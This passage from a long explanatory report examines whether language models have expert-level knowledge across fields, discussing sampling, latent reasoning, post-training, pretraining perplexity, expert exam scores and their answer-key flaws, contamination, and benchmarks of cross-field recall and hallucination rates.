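The models achieved this only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely options. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that in some position weak players find the best move 60% of the time and play each of four bad moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these frequencies and plays a bad move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.9. Close to zero, the model almost always plays the best move because it is the players' most common choice, so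 their individual blunders cancel out as they would in a vote.

A vote doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. If 60% make it and 40% play the right move, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of the right move from 0.4 to about 0.31. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the data.

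They also proved a result that bears more directly on knowledge of every field. Suppose there are 100 specialists, each of whom is always right in one field and guesses at random in the other 99, on questions with four options. On any question, the right answer gets 25.75% of the responses, 1% from the specialist and 24.75% from lucky guesses, while each wrong answer gets 24.75%. A model that always picks the most likely answer would therefore be right in every field, unlike any of the specialists.

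The margin is only one percentage point, however, and it depends on the other 99 guessing at random. If just two of them shared a misconception, they would outvote the specialist. People who write about subjects they don't know tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a real model has to learn which texts come from people who know the subject, as well as which answer is most common.

### Combining scattered evidence

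Averaging can produce only answers that somebody in the data already gives, but some knowledge in the literature can be found only by combining documents. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to thick blood, while a separate group found that fish oil thins the blood. Nobody had connected these findings before Swanson, who proposed fish oil as a treatment.

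Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether training alone can lead a model to such a conclusion. They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on short documents, each giving the distance between a known city and a city that appeared only under a code name. No document named the hidden city. Afterwards the models could state that it was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any steps or seeing the documents again. Other models learned whether a coin was biased from single flips, or which function connected pairs of numbers from the pairs alone.

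The inference was unreliable, especially for the weaker model and for complicated structures. The experiment's design also made the inference easier, because the training set contained many documents pointing to one hidden fact, whereas a link like Swanson's may depend on two papers.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) came closer to that case in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as whom a person married and where the spouse was born, and then asked where that person's spouse was born. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They succeeded when they could first write out the intermediate step, or when one of the two facts was real and already familiar from pretraining.

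So training doesn't automatically connect everything a model has read. A model that thinks before answering can connect two facts if something in the question leads it to recall both. That condition is hard to meet, because Swanson's achievement was to think of blood thickness at all.

### Predicting unpublished results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test close to Yudkowsky's example of the results section. The researchers took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a different outcome. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned a higher probability. The models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found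 none.

This is good evidence that a model can learn patterns from a literature that no single specialist has fully absorbed. But the task was narrow. People had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and reduced the possible outcomes to two, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

A later test in AI research had more mixed results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two competing research ideas and asked which had worked better in experiments the models could not have read about. OpenAI's o3, then a leading reasoning model, did no better than chance, even when it could look up related papers. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes, it chose correctly 77% of the time with the same lookup. On a subset of pairs about language processing, their system scored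 64% and human experts scored 49%.

The information needed for good predictions was apparently available in both studies, but o3 couldn't use it when simply asked to predict. Beating humans required training on the prediction task itself.

### What developers add to text

That kind of targeted training is now routine, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers is the form that relies least on imitation. A program checks each attempt, so nobody needs to have written down a solution. The argument that a model cannot exceed its sources therefore no longer applies, and the limit is instead how well the program checks answers.

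The gains are large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. They scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared openly downloadable reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). By that estimate, about half of the recent progress in open models didn't require better prediction of text. Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to the leading closed models.

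Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates abilities or brings out ones the model already has. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka (2026) similarly holds in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts more weight on reinforcement learning, describing it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

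In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of tries per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the original models solved more with hundreds of tries. This suggests that the training made the models more likely to use solution methods they already had, but added few new ones.

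That supports Pachocki's side, but the experiments used fairly small open models and methods from early 2025. The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem, because a user who can't tell which of 300 answers is right gains nothing from having the right one among them.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to start when a model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts and gets 16 attempts at each, it will see a success on only 1.6% of them and have no success to learn from on the rest. Many fields also have no quick way to check an answer. A program can verify a proof or run a piece of code, but it can't verify an interpretation of the causes of the First World War, and the effects of a treatment may take years to appear. Repeated attempts can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as when a small museum opened.

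Developers fill some of these gaps by paying doctors, lawyers, mathematicians and other specialists to write problems, worked solutions and marking schemes. This removes a limit of published text, which shows experts' finished work much better than how they produced it. Proofs in journals, for example, leave out the dead ends and often many of the steps.

When a model learns by copying worked solutions, however, the ceiling argument applies again, with the hired specialists as the new sources. It applies less to marking schemes, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Specialists can also write only a small amount of text compared with the trillions of words used in pretraining. A thousand of them writing 1,000 words a day for 250 days would produce 250 million words. Developers therefore have to choose which subjects and tasks are worth paying for,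 and the specialists' writing will still leave out anything they know but can't put into words.

Searching while answering helps with the memory limits described in the previous section, because a model can look up a paper that has only 20 citations or came out last week. Search also partly avoids the reversal curse, since a search engine can find the sentence about Oasis from the name of either the band or the club. But it returns only what someone has published, and the model still has to write the right query and judge whether the source is any good.

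Retrieving a few dozen pages also can't replace learning from a whole literature. The models that beat the neuroscientists drew on patterns across many thousands of papers, and no search query would have returned those patterns.

### Does text still have more to give?

If most of a model's knowledge comes from text, the supply of text could also limit what it learns. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They forecast that, if trends continued, developers would have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

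Developers can get more out of the available text by choosing it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text collections let a model reach the same score with 12 times less computation, and newer designs with 3.7 times less. The 2019 collection consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The makers of recent collections start from scrapes of the whole web and train a program to predict which documents will help a model most.

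Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models. A small model has limited capacity and needs carefully selected text, whereas a large one can still learn useful things from mediocre text. Strict selection also leaves less text, so the model has to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, rougher collection. They did not test synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. They have no particular reason to think synthetic data adds little, but if it does, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

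The best public evidence on whether this has happened is the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which Pachocki published. Log-perplexity is the pretraining penalty from the first section, averaged over text the model has not seen before, so lower is better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A lower score means that the model gave a higher probability to the piece of text that actually came next. The typical (geometric mean) probability was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76, and it would be about 50% in the range where OpenAI expects the further abilities.

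Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the newer pace held, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

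Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, measured by perplexity, GPT-5.2 was barely better pretrained than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. OpenAI's progress over that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. Companies also began calling their models PhD-level during those years, so at OpenAI the improvement behind that label came more from reinforcement learning and reasoning than from learning more from text.

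It is harder to say how long the steep part will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI is catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If that is right, the new slope is mostly a one-time gain, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

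The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, considers this possible but unlikely, and notes that the set of unseen text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are each harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the improvement during the flat years.

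Even so, pretraining clearly still produced gains in 2026, the first year of the range that Villalobos and colleagues had forecast. The curve can't show whether those gains came from new text, better selection, synthetic data or greater size. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training computation, which would at least isolate the effect of size. It is also unknown how far the penalty can still fall, since some text is unpredictable for any reader. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in the measure.

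The largest gap in this evidence, when applied to knowledge of every field, is the choice of text. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, which contains no botany or legal history. Ivanov's estimate for open models was about the same for code, web pages or a mixture, so code may be a reasonable stand-in for general ability. But it is a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts, because a model can get much better at predicting code without learning anything new about mosses.

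## How do models score on expert-level exams?

Passing expert exams is the easiest to test of the four readings of "PhD-level knowledge". Specialists write questions that each have one known answer, and a program or another language model marks the responses. Researchers have had to write harder and harder exams because models keep getting close to full marks on the existing ones.

### GPQA Diamond

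GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of multiple-choice questions, written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, that a skilled non-specialist should be unable to answer even with a search engine. One question is how far apart the energies of two quantum states must be for a physicist to distinguish them, given the states' lifetimes. The Diamond set has 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, specialists in the field answered these questions correctly, and at most one of three non-specialists did.

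People quote two scores for human experts, 65% and 81%. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, but those figures are for the larger set of questions from which the Diamond questions were picked. On the Diamond questions alone, the experts scored about 81%.

Both expert baselines are somewhat off. Diamond questions were chosen partly because experts had answered them correctly, so an expert's lucky guess could help a question into the set and also raise the experts' score on it, which makes 81% too high. The 65% is probably too low because the larger collection contained more unclear or wrong questions, on which a competent expert could lose marks.

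Models have passed both figures. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 31%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4o scored 50% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 86% in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, two of the leading models at the end of 2025, both scored 91.7%. By October 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' tests.

Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the test is saturated, with the best models scoring too near the ceiling to be distinguished. The top 21 models on its list are within 4 percentage points of each other, or about 8 of the test's 198 questions. If a model's true success rate on questions like these is 95%, its score has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points. Much of the ranking at the top could therefore be due to chance.

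### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to replace tests on which models were already scoring near the maximum. *Nature* published it in January 2026. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, including the humanities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the questions require graduate-level expertise or highly specialised knowledge. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Scale AI. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and 14% require understanding a diagram or figure.

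There is no overall human score to compare with the models' scores, because nobody could sit an exam that covers so many specialities. Each contributor knew the answers to their own questions, but that isn't a baseline for the whole exam.

Google reported a score of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By late August 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis leaves out questions with images, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Tools raise the scores further. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's own model, both with tools.

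SuperGPQA comes even closer to testing "every field", with questions from 285 graduate disciplines. But it is of little use for tracking the leading models, because OpenAI didn't include it in its launch results for GPT-6 Astra and Artificial Analysis doesn't run it.

### Exams closer to research

CritPt is a physics exam with problems at the level of a capable graduate student starting an independent research project, according to The Decoder. More than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote its 71 unpublished challenges and about 190 sub-tasks, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1% in late 2025. GPT-5.2 reached 11.6% around the turn of the year. A year later, the best result on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* was 35.7%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

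FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. It now has 338 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and the 43 hardest make up Tier 4. Two of the 43 are public, and Epoch AI normally tests models on the other 41. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 out of 41. OpenAI funded the exam and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could give its models an advantage. But Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 out of 41, according to OpenAI's announcement.

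*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these exams, may be the most informative. It contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert on a problem's topic could typically solve it in a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialities would take much longer. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed the conditions of a problem in one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. One question adapts a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people able to do so would have needed several.

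GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with access to web search and a computer for running code, for an average of under $3 per problem. The one it missed requires finding the equation behind a plotted curve, and no other model solved it either. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were all right. This check would have missed cases where the specialist and the model made the same mistake, but two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number.

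Weaker models made errors that an expert would notice. On the black-hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas from the original paper without adapting them to four dimensions.

Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on formulas that aren't given in the question, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This seems at odds with the earlier finding that models store little about rarely cited papers. However, a strong model can sometimes derive a formula it hasn't memorised, which it can't do with a fact like a museum's opening date. The result therefore shows that the models could produce the formulas they needed, but not how many they had memorised.

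The table compares the best scores available for the end of 2025 with the latest ones.

| Exam | End of 2025 | Latest available |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.7% (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026) |
| CritPt, original version | 11.6% (GPT-5.2) | 35.7% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
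| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | None: this version dates from June 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| TheoPhysEval | None: the exam dates from October 2026 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

The same generation of models gets nearly everything right on one set of research-level physics problems and about a third right on another. The gap is mostly due to how CritPt, one of the two sets, was graded.

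### Wrong answer keys and faulty marking

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere, including professors and graduate researchers, examined six physics exams, each reviewing questions in their own subfield. They looked at 308 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was defective, and in 95 the marking program had rejected a correct answer. The model had made a mistake in the other 19, or 6%.

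Some of the marking errors involve correct answers marked wrong or defective questions. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, and the model answered *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. The official answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the program gave the model no credit. A defective CritPt question asked for an energy without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

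GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on CritPt after Ansari and colleagues corrected the exam's materials and marking, compared with the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had reported. The corrected score covers 54 of the 70 challenges that Artificial Analysis runs, because the team lacked the specialists to review all of them. Ansari and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, while Artificial Analysis ran the original exam without the software that lets a model work as an agent. Tools can't explain the whole difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in either test and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%.

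GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% before the physicists repaired any questions, so faulty wording wasn't the main problem either. Until then, the only changes were to how the model worked and how the physicists marked its answers. They had derived their own solutions because they couldn't see the official ones.

CritPt's makers have since released a revised version, and results on it independently support higher scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that, when the revision came out, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Each must therefore have scored at least 43%, above the best result on the original. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its overall index.

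The correction to Humanity's Last Exam is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts removed 86 of the 202 questions that they judged defective, leaving 116. They reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Removing 86 questions on which a model earns nothing would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to 0.473 × 202 / 116, or about 82%, so the whole gain depends on the experts being right about the defects. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after cover different questions.

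Ansari and colleagues cite another audit, by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If so, someone who answered all those questions correctly would score only about 70% on them. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A score of 98% would probably have been impossible on the earlier version.

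Bad questions and marking partly explain the low scores of late-2025 models on CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody seems to have rerun those models on the corrected exams. The closest substitute is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, which scored 54.6% on the corrected CritPt challenges and 64.9% on the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Both scores are far above the published figures but well below those of the models released later that year.

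### Questions chosen because models failed them

Wrong answer keys are especially common in hard exams because of how their makers choose questions. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that the leading models of the time could answer. This filter removes easy questions, but it also tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

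Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. A filter that removes questions when the models' answers match the key would leave 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. This would raise the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21% before human review. Careful review can lower that share, but only a handful of people may be able to review questions this specialised.

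The same filter makes scores on a new exam start very low by design. A model that scores 5% on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong may do well on the typical question in the same field. Part of the rapid improvement that follows is real, and part is due to the artificially low starting point. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by keeping problems that models could solve, since they wanted a fair sample of calculations in theoretical physics. Their 98% is therefore better evidence about ordinary work of this kind than a score on an exam built to be as hard as possible. The sample is still uneven, because the organisers invited people they knew and because problems with checkable answers are easier to write in some areas of physics than in others.

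### Questions that leak into training

Once an exam is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training text, and the model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. GPQA Diamond's questions have been public for years. Humanity's Last Exam keeps some questions private to check whether models do worse on ones they can't have seen, and FrontierMath and CritPt rely on unpublished problems.

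In the corrected results from Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90 to 95% on the three exams that draw on published exercises and 79 to 88% on the three that specialists wrote from scratch. Contamination could explain some of that gap, but so could difficulty, since the published exercises include undergraduate problems.

But leaked answers can't explain the general level of the scores, because models now do about as well on unpublished problems as on public ones. TheoPhysEval is the clearest example, though Chandra and colleagues can't entirely rule out a leak. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and the questions could have reached an AI company that way.

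A model can also learn an exam's style without seeing its questions, since the problems that developers pay specialists to write are good preparation for GPQA. A rising exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows more. Li's comparison of models of the same size also suggested this.

### What a high score is evidence of

On corrected exams, the leading models of 2026 answer most well-posed physics questions, including ones that take a specialist a day. No one person could do this. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and a specialist in the area of one of the three example problems is unlikely to know even the terminology of the other two. It is therefore more natural to compare a model with a panel of specialists, each answering in their own area. A model that scores 98% on TheoPhysEval does about as well as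 the panel, whose answers also contained mistakes at first.

A model may not reliably answer questions that it can sometimes solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91% of the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in at least one of four attempts, but its average accuracy on a single attempt was only 79%.

Some of the remaining mistakes come from using a result where it doesn't apply. In one question, a projectile explodes and its fragments land in different places. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used the standard rule for the motion of the fragments' centre of mass, but that rule describes their positions at a single moment, and the fragments may land at different times. In another question, three attempts included a minus sign copied from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. Ansari and colleagues conclude that a model can know the relevant physics without checking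 whether a result applies. Judging when a standard method fails is a large part of expertise, and an exam tests this only when it includes a question where the method fails.

Exams also start from a question that someone else has already formulated. According to Chandra and colleagues, a theoretical physicist has to construct a theory, decide which questions to ask of it, and turn them into calculations before solving them. Their exam tests only the solving. Scale AI also says that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself show that a model can do research autonomously.

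Epoch AI argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) that the traditional kind of exam is no longer useful for comparing models with experts. These exams used text-only tasks with easily marked answers, which a human expert could complete within several hours and do better than a model. Epoch AI considers this format obsolete in science, mathematics and coding, and treats GPQA as the typical case.

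When this claim appeared, the low published scores on CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam seemed to contradict it. The later audits mostly remove that objection for CritPt and weaken it for Humanity's Last Exam. The claim is best supported in physics and mathematics, which most of these audits and unpublished exams cover. There is less evidence for it in fields such as history or law.

Epoch AI proposes exams that depart from the usual format in at least one way. For example, they could include more images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part was first used. The best models got about 40% right, on a task that people could probably finish in well under half an hour. Exams could also include tasks that take much longer, as professional work does, or that no human has managed, such as solving an open problem in mathematics.

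The remaining option is to accept answers that are hard to mark and judge them the way professions already judge their own members' work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. Epoch AI suggests extending the idea to law review articles, short-story competitions and best-paper awards at research conferences.

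## Is the knowledge equally good in every field?

The best evidence from exams is in physics and mathematics, but a claim about every field must also hold for law, farming and the history of painting. Scores are also hard to compare across fields. If a model scores lower in history than in philosophy, it may know less history, or the history questions may have been harder.

### Textbook knowledge in eleven disciplines

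In *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 62 university textbooks to build one exam covering 11 disciplines. They extracted 21,525 statements from the books and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, write false versions of them that still sound professional. To make a question, a program draws eight to ten statements at random, some true and some false. It offers four to eight options, each a combination of two to four statements, and the model being tested has to pick the combination of true ones. The program can produce new questions at any time, so a model can't have memorised the answers even if it has read the textbooks.

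GPT-5.1 scored highest with 62.1%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 61.8%. Random guessing would score about 18%. These scores don't measure how much of the textbooks' content the models have learned, because misjudging one statement can make the answer to a whole question wrong. DeepSeek-R1 judged 69% of statements correctly when they were given one at a time, but answered only 49% of the combined questions correctly.

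| Discipline | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 112 | 56% | 52% |
| Literature | 825 | 55% | 57% |
| History | 686 | 51% | 57% |
| Science | 1,242 | 64% | 63% |
| Medicine | 736 | 65% | 65% |
| Engineering | 881 | 67% | 63% |
| Management | 73 | 68% | 67% |
| Law | 189 | 70% | 64% |
| Education | 109 | 73% | 70% |
| Philosophy | 61 | 74% | 66% |
| Economics | 124 | 70% | 74% |

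OpenAI's o3 got the highest score in any discipline, 75% in education. The best score in agriculture was 56%, the lowest top score of any discipline. Liang and colleagues suggest that agricultural expertise may be scarce in training text, or that the field may depend on practical knowledge specific to a region.

The results only weakly support singling out agriculture. Its 112 questions all come from one subfield, probably from a single textbook, and a score of 56% on so few questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The top scores in history and literature were only about a point higher, and GPT-5.1 did worse in both than in agriculture. But several other models did far worse in agriculture than in any other discipline. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 33% there and at least 43% everywhere else. Either the field or that particular book is hard for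 these models.

The way Liang and colleagues made the false statements could also favour some disciplines. A false statement about history may differ from the true one only in a date, which a model has to recall. A false statement about philosophy may contain a contradiction, which a model can find by reasoning. Annotators checked the statements' form but didn't need to know the subject, so some of the "false" statements may be true.

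Comparing two models on the same questions avoids the problem of uneven difficulty. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same total score, but GPT-5.1 trails by 6 points in history, a gap unlikely to be an accident with 686 questions. At least one model's knowledge is therefore uneven across fields. Both scored far above chance but well below full marks in all 11 disciplines.

### Six domains and a penalty for wrong answers

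Artificial Analysis runs an exam that tests recall more directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. Models have no search engine and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

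The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partly correct ones, and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. When the exam appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the scores are low partly because the exam's makers used leading models to check that the questions were hard enough.

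No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues rescaled the scores within each domain, so their comparison shows which model is best in law but not whether models know more law than medicine. They also chose domains for their economic importance and heavy use of language models, so the exam is a poor guide to subjects with little of either.

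Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13 points, and its accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) was 14 percentage points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the last results on the original questions, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra came first with 44 points. The highest accuracy had risen from 39% to 67% in less than a year, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring highest. Artificial Analysis had published only a tenth of the questions, so leaked answers can't explain all of that rise.

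In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the exam with a 3,000-question version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so it warns against comparing the new scores with the old. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the company's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. The effort setting controls how much thinking a model does before it answers.

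| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The settings differ, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. If *A* is the accuracy in per cent and *h* the hallucination rate as a fraction, the score equals *A* − *h* × (100 − *A*). For Claude Opus 5.5, 48 = *A* − 0.5 × (100 − *A*), so *A* is about 65, and the model gave wrong answers to about 17% of all questions. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to about 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher because it gave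 about a quarter as many wrong answers.

A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original exam, 1%, but it is a very small model that is very unlikely to have learned many of the answers.

### What guessing costs a user who cannot check

Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the original questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Out of 100 questions, each failed to answer 61 correctly. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 of these (0.64 × 61) and GPT-5 to about 49 (0.81 × 61). The table adds a hypothetical model with the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4%.

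| Per 100 questions | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Wrong | 39.0 | 49.4 | 2.4 |
| Declined or partly right | 22.0 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| Chance that a definite answer is right | 50% | 44% | 94% |

The three are about equally useful to someone who can check every answer, because each supplies 39 correct answers and the wrong ones only waste time.

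A user who can't check a model's answers has to act on them. Suppose this user gains 1 point from a right answer and loses *L* points from a wrong one. The total over 100 questions is then 39 − *L* × (number wrong). Grok 4 does more harm than good once *L* exceeds 1, GPT-5 once it exceeds about 0.8, and the cautious model only once it exceeds 16. If a wrong drug dose does ten times as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 10), the totals are −351 for Grok 4, −455 for GPT-5 and +15 for the cautious model.

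Differences in quality between fields matter most to people working outside their own field, who are also the most attracted to a model that knows every field. A tax lawyer will notice many false statements about tax law but few about soil chemistry.

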